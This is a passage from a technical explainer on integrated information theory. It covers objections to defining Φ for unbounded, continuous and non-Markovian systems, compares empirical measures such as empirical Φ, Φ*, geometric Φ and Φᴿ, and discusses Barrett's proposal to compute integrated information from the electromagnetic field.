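The principle doesn't quite guarantee a unique experience, because two different structures could share the largest Φ. Albantakis and colleagues expect that such structures would in general be identical from the system's own perspective. This is plausible for symmetrical networks, but they don't prove it for every network. The principle is also an addition to the axioms, and someone who rejects it could break the ties differently.

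### Variables without limits

A uniform distribution over infinitely many whole numbers is impossible, because equal weights add up to infinity if they are above zero and to zero if they are not. For the same reason, a continuous variable without hard limits can't have a uniform distribution.

Barrett and Mediano's example is the voltage across a neuron's membrane. It stays within a familiar range in a healthy cell, but there is no precise limit on the voltages that are possible. They say that any system whose variables follow a normal or exponential distribution has the same problem. Some of IIT's developers accept the restriction. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham's *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism* (2023) acknowledges that the standard calculation does not extend to systems with infinitely many states in continuous time.

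Even with hard limits, a uniform distribution would depend on the choice of variable. For example, a transistor's current can rise tenfold over 60 millivolts. Equal weight for each millivolt puts half the probability in the lower 30 millivolts of that range, while equal weight for each unit of current puts only 24% there. Voltage and current describe the same states, so anyone applying IIT would need a reason to spread probability evenly over one and not the other.

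Allowing only grains with finitely many states might seem to fix this, but Barrett and Mediano reply that it would then be necessary to show that Φ has an upper limit as the grains get finer. In 2026, Barrett and colleagues were still uncertain whether such a limit exists.

A simple case suggests that the answer depends on noise. Suppose two voltages, each with a range of 700 millivolts, copy each other without noise, and each range is divided into k equal cells. Under the 2022 formula, φs is 2 log₂ k, which is 2 ibits for two cells and about 19 for 700. Because φs grows without limit as k increases, no grain maximizes it.

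If each copy has random noise of 2 millivolts, very fine cells make the next reading unpredictable and very coarse ones discard detail. If we ignore effects at the edges of the range, φs then peaks at roughly 8.6 ibits, with cells about 15 millivolts wide. Noise can therefore give φs the upper limit it otherwise lacks, at least when the range is fixed. But doubling the permitted range adds about 1.6 ibits, even if the system never reaches the extra voltages, so φs has no definite value for a membrane without definite voltage limits.

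### A random walk with a threshold

Barrett and Mediano's remaining objection concerns systems with memory, where the present state alone doesn't fix the probabilities in IIT's table.

They illustrate this with a random walk, a number S that goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. The walk is memoryless, since its next position depends only on its present one. But suppose an instrument records only whether S is above some threshold. This record does have memory, because when it reads "above", the chance that it will read "above" again depends on how long ago the walk crossed the threshold. Just after crossing upwards, the walk is one place above the threshold, so its chance of staying above at the next step is 1/2. If it does stay above, it is two places up and certain to stay above for one more step. After that the chance is 3/4.

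To fill in the transition table, one needs a single probability that a walk now above the threshold will still be above it one step later. Only a walk in the lowest position above the threshold can cross, and it does so half the time. If N positions above the threshold are equally likely, the chance of staying above is

1 − 1/(2N).

This is 0.9 for N = 5 and 0.99 for N = 50. The walk has no highest position, so no value of N is correct, and a uniform distribution over all the positions doesn't exist.

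One could use the limit as N grows, which is 1. But IIT interprets the transition table as a list of what the system can do, so a probability of 1 for staying above the threshold would mean that a walk above it can never come down. A random walk of this kind is certain to keep crossing its threshold, however long it runs. The limit is correct in the narrower sense that crossings become an ever smaller fraction of the steps. A walk that starts beside the threshold crosses it about 80 times on average in 10,000 steps and about 800 times in a million.

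The choice of N also changes the result. If the record is a single binary unit with N positions on each side, φs under the 2022 formula rises from 0.76 ibits for N = 5 to 0.98 ibits for N = 50. Under the 2025 revision, it falls from 0.15 to about 0.01 ibits over the same change in N.

The example therefore supports the objection, but less directly than Barrett and Mediano suggest. With a fixed N, the record still has memory, but the probability is definite. The infinite range of positions makes the probability undefined, and this is their earlier objection to unlimited variables. In the finite case, memory only makes the table inaccurate. For N = 5, the true chance of staying above for two steps in a row is 0.85, while a memoryless unit with a probability of 0.9 per step would give 0.81.

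### Is one grain with memory enough?

Barrett and Mediano think that if Φ is undefined at even one grain, it is undefined for the whole system, because IIT takes the maximum over all grains and that maximum is unknown when a value is missing. This matters for brains, where they cite evidence of memory at levels from scalp recordings of electrical activity down to currents through single membrane channels.

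Danilczuk, Pokropski and Suffczynski (2026), in *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, ran into the problem in practice. They simulated three simple neurons, each of which adds up its inputs, leaks voltage over time, and fires and resets when its voltage reaches a threshold. They recorded each neuron as 1 when it fired and 0 otherwise, and calculated Φ under IIT 3.0.

When the voltage leaked away completely within one time step, the neurons behaved as logic gates and the results matched published values. With slower leaks, silent neurons can have different voltages, which the binary record doesn't show. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 millivolts, loses half its voltage at each step, and gains 62.5 millivolts per step from one neighbour. Starting from zero, its voltage rises to 62.5, then 93.75, then 109.4, when it fires. Its recorded state is the same before the second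 and third steps, silent with one active neighbour, but it fires only on the third.

Danilczuk and colleagues built their table by counting how often one recorded state followed another in the simulation. The model was deterministic, but the table contained fractions, partly because it left out the voltages. Average Φ tended to rise as the leak became slower. But slower leaks also leave more of the past in the voltages, so omitting them could explain part of the trend. The researchers acknowledge that their method may violate the Markov requirement and leave open when the method is valid.

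Recording the voltages would remove this memory but would require many more states. With 100 voltage levels per neuron, the three neurons have a million joint states. A more realistic model, which also tracks the membrane channels and synapses, needs 15 variables for three neurons, which would give 32,768 states even if each variable had only two values.

The example also suggests a reply to Barrett and Mediano, which is that memory comes from an incomplete description. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, attributes to recent versions of IIT the similar view that fundamental causal events are Markovian but their physical manifestations may not be. In the published version of IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues assume parts of this view without arguing for it. Their probabilities depend only on the preceding state, they assume a complete description of the system,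 and they expect that causation ultimately comes down to probabilities between "atomic" units. They add that models used in practice will be neither complete nor atomic.

Classical physics fits this view well, because if one knows the position and velocity of every particle, or the complete state of a field, earlier states add nothing to the prediction. If the smallest units are memoryless, finite in number and have finitely many states, IIT's procedure for deriving a larger unit's table from theirs can assign probabilities to a coarser grain even when that grain's observed behaviour has memory, so memory at one grain would not make Φ undefined.

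The reply works only if the finest level has finitely many states. If that level is a continuous field, or a walk with no highest position, the procedure has to average over infinitely many hidden states, and the uniform distribution this requires doesn't exist. Barrett and colleagues still hold that a single grain with memory is enough to make the calculation undefined.

### Adding the past or the future

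Barrett and Mediano consider a fix that keeps the coarse record but uses the last k states instead of only the present one. One would treat every such history as equally likely and check whether the result converges as k grows. They reject this because it fails for non-ergodic systems, whose long-run behaviour doesn't settle into stable statistics. An example is the random walk, which keeps spreading further from its starting point.

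Another difficulty is that a uniform distribution over histories gives impossible sequences the same weight as any others. The walk's record can never be "below, above, above, below", for example, because after two steps above the threshold the walk is two places above it and can't cross back at the next step. Nearly all long sequences chosen at random contain such an impossible stretch, and the walk's dynamics assign no probabilities to what comes after it.

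Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull, who have put IIT into a general mathematical form, suggested working with entire future trajectories as well as the next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that this doesn't help with partitions. Cutting a connection in IIT requires predicting how one part will develop when nothing is known about the present state of another, which is done by treating the other part's present states as equally likely. If that other part has memory, its influence also depends on its past, which this procedure leaves unspecified.

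The reply seems right for coarse records. Suppose one neuron in the simulation receives input from a second, which IIT treats as equally likely to be firing or silent. If the second neuron is silent, its voltage could be anywhere below the threshold, and the whole future trajectory depends on its exact value. Adding the voltage to the description would remove this ambiguity, but then the next state alone would work as well as the whole trajectory.

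### Deriving the uniform past

Kearney's proposal starts from the maximum entropy principle in statistical physics, which selects the probability distribution that assumes the least beyond what is known. Maximum caliber applies the same idea to paths, the sequences of states that a system can follow. More broadly, Kearney aims to connect IIT with the free energy principle, a theory of how organisms maintain themselves and learn.

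For a single step, the entropy of the paths is the entropy of the starting states plus the average uncertainty about the next state. In a deterministic system, each state fixes the next, so the second term is zero. The entropy of the paths is then greatest when all starting states are equally likely, which gives the uniform distribution over past states that IIT uses. Fixing the present state and maximising again gives equal weight to every past state that could have led to it. For the AND gate that is off, these are the same three equally likely pasts as before. This is how Kearney derives the cause and effect repertoires of version 3.0.

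The match doesn't extend to noisy systems. Suppose a binary unit has only one possible next state when it is in state 0, but two equally likely next states when it is in state 1. There are three possible paths, and the entropy is greatest when each has a probability of 1/3. The unit therefore starts in state 1 with a probability of 2/3, whereas version 4.0 would give each starting state a probability of 1/2. In this case, Kearney's principle is an alternative to the uniform past and doesn't justify it.

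Maximum entropy also doesn't solve the problem of unlimited variables, because over an infinite range it gives a definite answer only with extra constraints. For instance, fixing the mean and variance of a voltage gives a normal distribution. But someone has to supply the mean and variance, and Barrett and Mediano object that any starting distribution other than the uniform one brings in arbitrary information held by an observer. Kearney's derivation of the IIT repertoires assumes a finite, deterministic and memoryless system, so it doesn't address memory either. It does help with this problem by giving the uniform past a rationale that might extend to other kinds of system.

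### Replacing the formula

Barrett and Mediano suggest two more radical changes. One would use quantities related to Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how much new information a system produces per step. To calculate it, one divides the possible states into finitely many cells, finds the average uncertainty about the next cell given all the earlier ones, and takes the upper limit over all such divisions. For example, repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and discarding the whole part reveals one more of its binary digits each time. For almost every starting number, this produces 1 bit per step, and dividing the interval more finely doesn't increase this rate.

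Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is attractive because it handles memory and takes a limit over grains, so no particular grain has to be chosen. But it weights states by how often the system visits them, which IIT's uniform distribution is meant to avoid. It is also an average over time, while Φ is defined for a particular state at a particular moment. It is zero for every deterministic system with finitely many states, and continuous random noise typically makes it infinite. A version of Φ based on it would still need a way to compare a whole with its parts. Barrett and Mediano add that the standard version of the entropy covers only ergodic systems, and point to generalised entropies as a possible extension.

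Barrett and Mediano also suggest calculating integrated information from the geometry and topology of a system's state at a single instant, without using its past or future. Such a formula would need no transition probabilities and no uniform past, so memory and unlimited variables would cause no trouble. It would still need a non-arbitrary way to measure differences between configurations, which they consider the harder problem.

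IIT would have to give up a central claim if Φ depended only on a system's present state. Two binary units that copy each other and two unconnected units can both be in the state (1,0). Under the present theory, these systems are completely different because they would respond differently to intervention, but a formula that used only the state would give both the same Φ. Barrett and Mediano answer that mechanisms would still matter, because only a complex set of mechanisms can produce a system with many complex configurations. Their answer makes mechanisms a precondition for consciousness, whereas IIT identifies consciousness with the structure of causes and effects. The objection is weaker for a fundamental field, which follows the same equations everywhere, so its complete state determines how it will change.

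### What researchers have calculated

Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, or even for a realistic model of one. The three simulated neurons are not an exception, because their binary states leave out the voltages that drive them. Researchers calculate related quantities from brain recordings, and some of those measures handle continuous signals and memory, but Barrett and colleagues classify them as proxies. To count as approximations of Φ for a brain, these measures would need a definite value to approximate and a limit on their error, and they have neither.

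Albantakis and colleagues also say that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units, but they attribute this to the number of calculations and experiments required. The numbers of possible systems, partitions and distinctions multiply together, and the whole analysis has to be repeated at many grains. The researchers are working on bounds and approximations for larger systems. These could make the analysis practical for a finite, memoryless network, but they can't provide a uniform distribution where none exists.

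Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether anyone can revise IIT so that its quantities are well defined and compatible with fundamental physics. Even then, they say, someone would need to prove that no other procedure fits the axioms.

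## Measures of integrated information for continuous signals

IIT's own formulas can't be applied to a typical brain recording, because it consists of continuous voltages whose future depends on more than their present values. *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (Barrett and Seth, 2011) replaced IIT's uniform distribution over past states with the distribution observed when a researcher records the system without perturbing it, and most later measures do the same.

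### Empirical Φ

Barrett and Seth adapted version 2.0 of the theory. Their measure uses mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. Suppose a partition divides a system X into parts A and B. One takes the mutual information between the whole's past and present states and subtracts the same quantity for each part on its own:

φ = I(X past; X present) − I(A past; A present) − I(B past; B present).

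"Past" here means the state a chosen number of time steps earlier. Empirical Φ is the value of φ across the system's weakest division into two parts. Barrett and Seth find this division after correcting for parts of unequal size.

The formula works for systems with memory, although it ignores every state except the two it compares. It also works for continuous variables because, although their uncertainty grows without limit as the resolution gets finer, the growing terms cancel in mutual information. Mutual information also stays the same under any one-to-one change of variable, so a transistor's voltage and its current would give the same answer. The main requirement is that the system be random and stationary (its statistics don't change over time), so that a long recording reveals its statistics.

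Estimating a full probability distribution for many continuous variables takes a great deal of data. If the variables follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, their covariances are enough:

I(X past; X present) = ½ log₂ [det Σ(X present) / det Σ(X present | X past)].

The first matrix, Σ(X present), holds the variances and covariances of the present state. The second holds the variances and covariances that remain once the past is known. Each determinant measures how widely the possible states spread, so their ratio gives the factor by which knowing the past reduces this spread.

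For example, take two variables, each equal to half the other's previous value plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Their stationary variance v satisfies v = v/4 + 1, so v is 4/3. The two variables are uncorrelated at any one moment, so the first determinant is 16/9. Once the past is known, only the noise remains, so the second determinant is 1. The whole therefore carries ½ log₂(16/9) = log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Neither variable carries any information about its own previous value, because each depends only on the other, so empirical Φ is also about 0.415 bits.

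Barrett and Seth proposed using the same calculation for non-Gaussian data and called the result autoregressive Φ. It compares how well a linear regression predicts one state from the other in the whole system and in its parts. In the example, knowing the whole system's past reduces the error variance for each variable from 4/3 to 1. Autoregressive Φ equals empirical Φ for Gaussian systems. For other systems, it captures only linear relationships, so replacing voltage with current could change its value.

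### Recording instead of intervening

Barrett and Seth acknowledge that replacing the uniform distribution with the observed one changes the measure from representing everything a system could do to representing what it does. They describe this as a move from capacity to process and connect it with William James's view of consciousness as a process. Empirical Φ is also an average over time, not a value for a particular state.

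Their simulations include a case where the two approaches disagree. They calculated empirical Φ for networks of eight variables with equally strong links. An open chain with one-way links scored 0.032 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), a closed one-way ring 0.065 and a two-way ring 0.128. The chain is purely feed-forward, so IIT would give it a φs of zero.

The correction for unequal parts also made the estimates unstable in one network, where two divisions were almost tied as the weakest. Random variation between simulated recordings determined which one was selected, so the estimates clustered around two values, 0.127 and 0.097.

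### Negative values

Empirical Φ can be negative. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of two unconnected bits that never change but start out equal. The pair carries 1 bit of information about its past, and so does each bit alone, so φ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

The copying pair used to illustrate IIT gives the same result if it is only observed alternating between (1,0) and (0,1), because each unit's record looks like that of a unit that flips itself. The pair and each of its units carry 1 bit, so φ is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. IIT's 2022 formula gives the pair 2 ibits because it also counts (0,0) and (1,1), which the pair never enters. Strictly, Barrett and Seth's measure applies only to random systems. But if the copying occasionally fails, the pair eventually goes through all four states, and its empirical Φ over a very long recording is close to 2 bits. A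 recording too short to contain an error still gives −1.

Oizumi, Amari and colleagues argue in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) that integrated information should never be below zero or above the information in the whole system. They tested empirical Φ on two units, each receiving 0.4 times the sum of both units' previous values, plus noise. The whole system carries 0.74 bits of information about its past. Empirical Φ is 0.12 bits when the noise is independent, but turns negative before the noise correlation reaches 0.2. At perfect correlation, the units are copies of each other and empirical Φ is −0.74 bits.

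An alternative measure, Φ*, treats the calculation of integrated information as a decoding problem. A decoder that reconstructs the past from the present recovers all the mutual information between them if it has the correct model of the system. Φ* is the amount of information lost if the decoder's model treats the parts as independent. This loss is never negative and never exceeds the mutual information. It equals the Φ of IIT 2.0 if the past distribution is uniform.

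Geometric Φ, which Oizumi developed with Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Shun-ichi Amari, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real system and the closest model in which no part influences another part's future. These models still allow parts to be correlated at a single moment, so the divergence reflects only the influences they exclude. *Geometry of Information Integration* (2017) places Φ* in the same framework, as the distance to a family of models with one adjustable parameter.

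Another approach changes how empirical Φ handles information that both parts share. The whole contains this information once, but the formula subtracts it twice, once for each part. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) identifies this double subtraction as the source of the negative values and proposes a revised measure, Φᴿ, that adds the shared information back. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) reports that Φᴿ has also worked better in analyses of brain imaging.

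Three other measures recur in this literature. Stochastic interaction is the increase in uncertainty about the past when the parts are considered separately, and it equals empirical Φ plus the mutual information between the parts at a single moment. Integrated synergy measures only the information that the parts provide jointly and not separately. It depends on a definition of redundancy, and researchers don't agree on one. Causal density is the average flow of information from one variable to another.

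The two half-copying variables show how far these measures can diverge. The table gives each measure's value in bits for independent noise and for noise with a correlation of 0.9. The values for synergy and Φᴿ use a common definition of redundancy, the smallest amount of information that any single part provides.

| Measure | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Φ | 0.42 | 0.09 |
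| Stochastic interaction | 0.42 | 1.29 |
| Φ* | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Geometric Φ | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Revised Φ (Φᴿ) | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Integrated synergy | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Causal density | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The connections are the same in both columns, and the whole carries 0.415 bits in each. IIT can't determine which measure responds correctly to the noise, because its formulas assume that noise is uncorrelated between units.

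### Tegmark's classification

Tegmark, a physicist who has also written about integration in quantum systems, tried to organize these options. He represents a system by its table of transition probabilities and approximates that table with one in which two parts of the system evolve separately. He then measures integration by how poor the approximation is.

This procedure allows five ways to construct the approximation, four options for which states to compare, three assumptions about what is known of the present state, and seven ways to measure distance. That makes 420 nominal measures, but most turn out to be zero, undefined or identical to others. Tegmark lists 21 separate measures that use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance, and only a handful of them have no major drawback.

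IIT's own choice, uniform noise, is one of the options that are undefined for continuous signals. Tegmark adds that it is unrealistic for brains, because neurons would fire about half the time, more than during an epileptic seizure. His "mild noising" instead gives the severed part its observed distribution.

The classification also shows that researchers disagree about what integration means. Suppose two bits are both 0, then either both stay 0 or both become 1, with equal probability. The past provides no information about the outcome, but stochastic interaction is 1 bit because the same random event affects both bits. Critics object that no information passes between the bits. A defender could reply that the shared event links them, and Tegmark considers the question debatable.

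IIT also requires integration to be zero when influence runs only one way. Empirical Φ, stochastic interaction and Φ* don't meet this requirement, but a few of Tegmark's other measures do. One calculates how much the rest of the system helps to predict a part's future and how much it helps to reconstruct that part's past, then takes the smaller value. Tegmark gives a formula for both values in Gaussian systems. Taking the smaller one resembles how φs takes the smaller of a cause and an effect value.

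### Deterministic systems

Empirical Φ doesn't apply to systems without randomness, such as a field that obeys classical equations exactly. Tajima and Kanai (2017) propose counting dimensions of uncertainty instead of bits in *Integrated information and dimensionality in continuous attractor dynamics*. An attractor is the set of states a system stays in once it has settled.

Two continuous variables that each depend on both previous values illustrate Tajima and Kanai's index. Knowing both present values generally narrows the previous state to a finite number of points, so the uncertainty has zero dimensions. Knowing only the first variable narrows the previous state to a curve, which leaves one dimension of uncertainty about that variable's own past. The same is true of the second. The partitioned system therefore has two dimensions of uncertainty and the whole has none, so the index is 2.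 For two disconnected variables it is 0. If influence runs only one way, the index for the pair is 1, whereas IIT's φs would be 0.

Stretching or bending the coordinates doesn't change the index, so it doesn't matter whether one uses voltage or current. Computing the index also doesn't require observing every variable. In a deterministic system whose variables all interact, one can generally reconstruct the shape of the whole attractor from the history of one variable, a technique called delay embedding. Tajima and Kanai apply it to a single variable by separating its present value from an earlier one, and again get 2.

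Delay embedding also poses a problem for extending IIT's states to include their history. If one part's history already contains information about everything that interacts with it, cutting the system in space may lose no information. Tajima and Kanai recognise that it is then unclear what a spatial partition means.

Because the index counts dimensions, it can't distinguish weak coupling from strong coupling. Two oscillators that barely influence each other would score the same as two tightly linked ones. Real recordings also contain noise, which tends to fill every available dimension.

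### The measures compared

In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) tested six measures on the same simulated networks: empirical Φ, stochastic interaction, synergy, Φ*, geometric Φ and causal density. In each network, a variable's next value was a weighted sum of present values plus Gaussian noise. They considered only divisions into equal halves, so that differences in the choice of partition wouldn't affect the comparison.

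Mediano and colleagues began with Oizumi and colleagues' two-unit model. They argue that integrated information should approach zero as the noise correlation approaches 1 and the units become copies of each other. Only synergy, Φ* and causal density did. Geometric Φ stayed the same, stochastic interaction grew without limit, and empirical Φ became negative.

The results for larger networks were less clear. In an eight-variable network, synergy rose slightly with noise correlation instead of falling. In random networks, synergy and causal density fell as the correlation rose, while Φ* increased. No two measures agreed across all the tests.

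The team also compared six wiring patterns, scaled to the same overall strength. On most measures, a one-way ring scored highest and a fully connected network lowest. Networks with more complex "small-world" wiring, which combines local clusters with long-range shortcuts, tended to integrate less information. The rankings by Φ*, geometric Φ and synergy had correlations of around −0.4 with a standard small-world index.

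The result for the one-way ring reverses Barrett and Seth's finding that a two-way ring scores about twice as high. Barrett and Seth gave every link the same strength, so each variable in the two-way ring received twice as much input. When Mediano and colleagues equalised overall strength instead, the two-way ring lost its advantage. Whether one architecture integrates more than another therefore depends on how the researcher scales the connections, as well as on the choice of measure.

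Mediano and colleagues recommend further work on synergy, Φ* and causal density, and say that empirical Φ behaves erratically. They also warn against treating any of the six measures as an approximation or generalisation of IIT's own Φ.

Later work has mostly used the revised Φ. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) calculated this measure and empirical Φ exactly for pairs of interacting random walkers. Neither measure tracked the strength of the interaction. For empirical Φ, changing the time lag could change which system scored highest. Two variants kept the order constant, but the less strongly interacting systems scored higher.

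*Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) applied the revised Φ to electrode recordings of neurons during learning. The researchers reduced the activity to binary states in time windows of 1 to 64 milliseconds, calculated Φᴿ for pairs of electrodes, and then looked for strongly connected groups. To stay closer to IIT, they estimated transition probabilities only from trials in which they stimulated the network. Stimulation is an intervention, but it doesn't come close to putting the network into every possible state. Researchers are still proposing new measures, such as the synergy-based measure in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026).

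### Proxies and approximations

Some researchers describe such calculations as estimates of Φ itself, as in *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography*, a study of people in different states of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues object to this language because the measures have no known limit on their error. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket because physicists can calculate how far apart the two predictions could be. The measures are more like gross domestic product, which is an informative proxy for a country's standard of living even though no formula connects the two.

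With 3,000 data points per simulated recording, Barrett and Seth's estimates of empirical Φ varied by less than 11% for all but one of their basic networks. Empirical Φ is a proxy for IIT's Φ, so each estimate of it is also a proxy for IIT's Φ.

A proxy can agree with the original measure in a few examples without approximating it in general. Barrett and Seth also compared empirical Φ with Φ from version 2.0 of the theory, which they extended to continuous systems by assuming the maximum entropy distribution for each variable's observed variance. The two values were close for most of the nine networks, but for one network empirical Φ was 0.25 and the extended version was 0.125, with the two calculations selecting different partitions.

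The proxy with the best record is the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors use it to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues regard these results as encouraging for IIT but compatible with weaker versions of the theory and arguably with rival theories. Proof-of-principle studies have related the index to an earlier version of Φ in small systems of logic gates, but researchers cannot make the same comparison for a realistic brain model because Φ has no defined value for one.

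### Voltages recorded from a chip

Suppose an engineer records voltages at many points in a processor while it runs a program, and finds a high empirical Φ. This would show that the voltages together carried more information about their past during that run than the two halves did separately, but not that the halves affected each other.

For example, a random stream of bits might reach one wire and, a clock cycle later, reach a second wire by a separate route. The first wire's past then predicts the second wire's present perfectly, and empirical Φ for the two is 1 bit. But forcing the first wire to a different value would not change the second, so their φs is zero. Chips have many such shared signals, including the clock and fluctuations in the power supply.

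Even an idle circuit could score highly, because mutual information doesn't depend on a signal's scale. A few millivolts of interference count as much as a full swing between 0 and 1. A low or negative score would also be inconclusive, because a reliable circuit, like the copying pair, enters only the states its program produces.

To find out which points affect which others, the engineer would have to set the voltages and observe what follows. Even then, φs would depend on the choice of voltage levels and the version of the formula.

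## Barrett's proposal to compute integrated information from the electromagnetic field

In *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, Adam Barrett of the University of Sussex proposes computing integrated information from the electromagnetic field itself, to avoid having to choose where to attach probes to a chip and how finely to read their voltages. Under his field integrated information hypothesis, consciousness arises from information intrinsic to the configuration of a fundamental field, and the more intrinsic integrated information a patch of field has, the more conscious it is. Barrett gave no formula for this quantity in 2014, and in 2026 he and his colleagues still listed a field version of IIT as future work.

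### The argument for fields

Barrett's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. IIT treats consciousness as a fundamental property of matter, like mass or charge.
2. Physicists describe matter at the most fundamental level as fields.
3. Information can be intrinsic, or independent of outside observers, only to something fundamental. At any other level, an observer has chosen the level.
4. Consciousness must therefore be information intrinsic to the configuration of a fundamental field.

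Barrett calls a field "fundamental" if it isn't a combination of simpler fields. In the standard model of particle physics, each type of particle has its own field, and the particles are small ripples moving through it. The photon, for example, is a ripple in the electromagnetic field.

The hypothesis keeps much of IIT. A patch of field with a lot of integrated information would have a high-dimensional informational structure, and the geometry and topology of that structure would determine what the experience is like. Barrett also accepts that tiny amounts of consciousness, which he calls "germs", would exist throughout the universe.

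### Why the electromagnetic field

Barrett allows that every field has, in principle, the potential for consciousness. Physicists have proposed that a symmetry connected the fields when the universe began and broke as the universe cooled. Barrett thinks it is simpler to suppose that the potential existed from the start than that it appeared when the symmetry broke. He focuses on the electromagnetic field because he thinks only its physics allows complex structures.

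| Field | Barrett's assessment |
|---|---|
| Strong and weak | The forces don't reach much beyond the width of an atomic nucleus |
| Gravitational | The force only attracts, so gravity alone can't build complex structures |
| Matter fields, such as the electron field | They have little structure beyond the ripples that are particles |
| Higgs | It is essentially uniform |
| Electromagnetic | The force acts over large distances, both attracts and repels, and makes chemistry possible |

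The case against the matter fields is the weakest. Individual ripples in the electron field may be simple, but their arrangement in a brain is extremely intricate. The positions of the charges also largely determine the electric field around them. If the electromagnetic field qualifies because it is complex, the arrangement of the matter that produces it should count too.

Barrett thinks he can leave quantum effects aside because neurons process information mainly through electrical signals that classical physics describes well. This assumption is very safe at the frequencies of brain rhythms. A photon at 10 hertz has less than a hundred-billionth of the typical energy of thermal motion at body temperature, so thermal fluctuations are far too large for the field's division into photons to matter.

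Neurons still matter in Barrett's proposal as the "scaffolding" that sustains complex field configurations. He rejects the idea that the brain's field could exist independently of its neurons and synapses, which distinguishes his proposal from the earlier field theories of Susan Pockett and Johnjoe McFadden. He considers neural activity the only useful level of description for explaining how someone perceives or thinks a particular thing. He uses the field to address the more fundamental question of why matter has experience at all.

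*Sensing Qualia* objects that the brain's fields look more like by-products of neural activity than drivers of thought and action. This objection is somewhat convincing for the weak fields that spread outside neurons, but less so for the field across a neuron's membrane, which pushes ions through the channels and is part of how the neuron works. Barrett's hypothesis covers the whole field, including the part across the membrane.

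### What a formula would have to do

Barrett wants the measure to be frame invariant, as fundamental quantities in physics are. Its value should not depend on the units for distance, time, charge or field strength, or on the orientation or origin of the coordinates. It should apply to any patch of space-time without a prior model of its contents. It should also work in continuous space and time, because a formula with a fixed resolution could miss finer structure. He makes an exception for the Planck scale, where continuous models break down, because he argues that nothing complex exists there. Researchers can only measure a field at separate points, but they could treat the result as an approximation to the continuous formula.

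Relativity adds a requirement that Barrett doesn't list, that the formula's result not depend on the observer's motion. A charge at rest has only an electric field, but someone moving past it also measures a magnetic one. Observers moving relative to each other also disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, and so about the field's configuration at a given moment. For an observer passing a brain at 30 kilometres a second, the disagreement is at most about 0.05 picoseconds. That hardly matters in practice, but a fundamental formula would have to deal with it, perhaps by using the frame in which the brain is at rest.

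IIT's method of intervention also fits fields badly, because an experimenter can't set the field at neighbouring points independently. By Gauss's law, the net electric flux out of any closed surface is proportional to the charge inside, so if there is no charge inside, the flux entering must equal the flux leaving. Replacing the field on one side of a boundary with random values, as an IIT partition would, amounts to adding imaginary charges along the boundary. A field version of IIT would need a different way to partition a system.

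The demand for no preferred grain creates another problem. Barrett expects a tree to have very little consciousness because it has no complex electromagnetic field. But at the scale of atoms, the field inside wood is about as intricate as the field inside a brain, and it is strong. The field at the electron's usual distance in a hydrogen atom is about 500 billion volts per metre, tens of thousands of times stronger than the field across a neuron's membrane. If researchers should measure field values as finely as possible, the formula has to explain why the larger patterns that neurons create count for so much more than the atomic detail that brains share with trees. A formula that just added up complexity at every scale would probably rate brains and trees about equally.

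### Thermodynamic entropy

Barrett's only suggestion about the form of the measure is that thermodynamic entropy might work better than Shannon entropy, which most measures of integrated information use. Shannon entropy is the average uncertainty about which of several possible states a system is in, and Barrett points out that it was designed to describe an external observer's knowledge. Physicists can measure thermodynamic entropy from heat and temperature. For example, melting a gram of ice at 273 kelvin takes 334 joules, which raises its entropy by 334/273, or about 1.2 joules per kelvin, regardless of what anyone knows about the molecules.

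He describes this as speculation, and the contrast between the two entropies is less sharp than it looks. In statistical physics, a substance's entropy depends on how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its large-scale state, and someone has to choose which large-scale properties define that state. Suppose a container holds a mole of neon-20 on one side of a wall and a mole of neon-22 on the other, at the same pressure. Removing the wall raises the entropy by 11.5 joules per kelvin if the description distinguishes the two isotopes, but doesn't change it if the description treats them as the same gas.

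Another problem is that the electromagnetic field's thermodynamic entropy makes sense only in quantum theory. A classical field can vibrate at an unlimited number of frequencies, and classical physics assigns each vibration the same average thermal energy, so the total is infinite. Max Planck's solution to this problem in 1900 began quantum theory. Barrett's suggestion is therefore hard to reconcile with his hope of leaving quantum effects aside.

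Entropy also doesn't measure integration. In quantum theory, a litre of otherwise empty space at body temperature contains thermal radiation with an entropy of about 3 trillion bits, yet the radiation has no organised structure. A measure built on entropy would still need a way to compare the whole with its parts.

### The exchange in 2016 and the proposal in 2026

Barrett returned to the subject in *A comment on Tononi & Koch (2015) Consciousness* (2016), and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch answered in *A reply to Barrett (2016)*. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* summarises two objections from Barrett's work. The first is that IIT's maximum quantities tend to infinity on a continuous field unless a grain is specified. The second is that Φ can never be zero, because real physical interactions always run both ways.

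Geometry gives a rough idea of why the values grow. Halving the width of the cells in a block of field quadruples the number of adjacent pairs of cells across any plane that divides the block. If each pair adds even a small fixed amount to the loss from a cut along that plane, the loss grows without limit as the cells shrink. This applies to a field without noise under the 2022 formula for φs. The cap in the 2025 revision would reduce the value to zero, so neither version gives a useful answer.

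The second objection generalises the problem with a chip's wiring diagram: if influence always runs both ways, no physical system is purely feed-forward.

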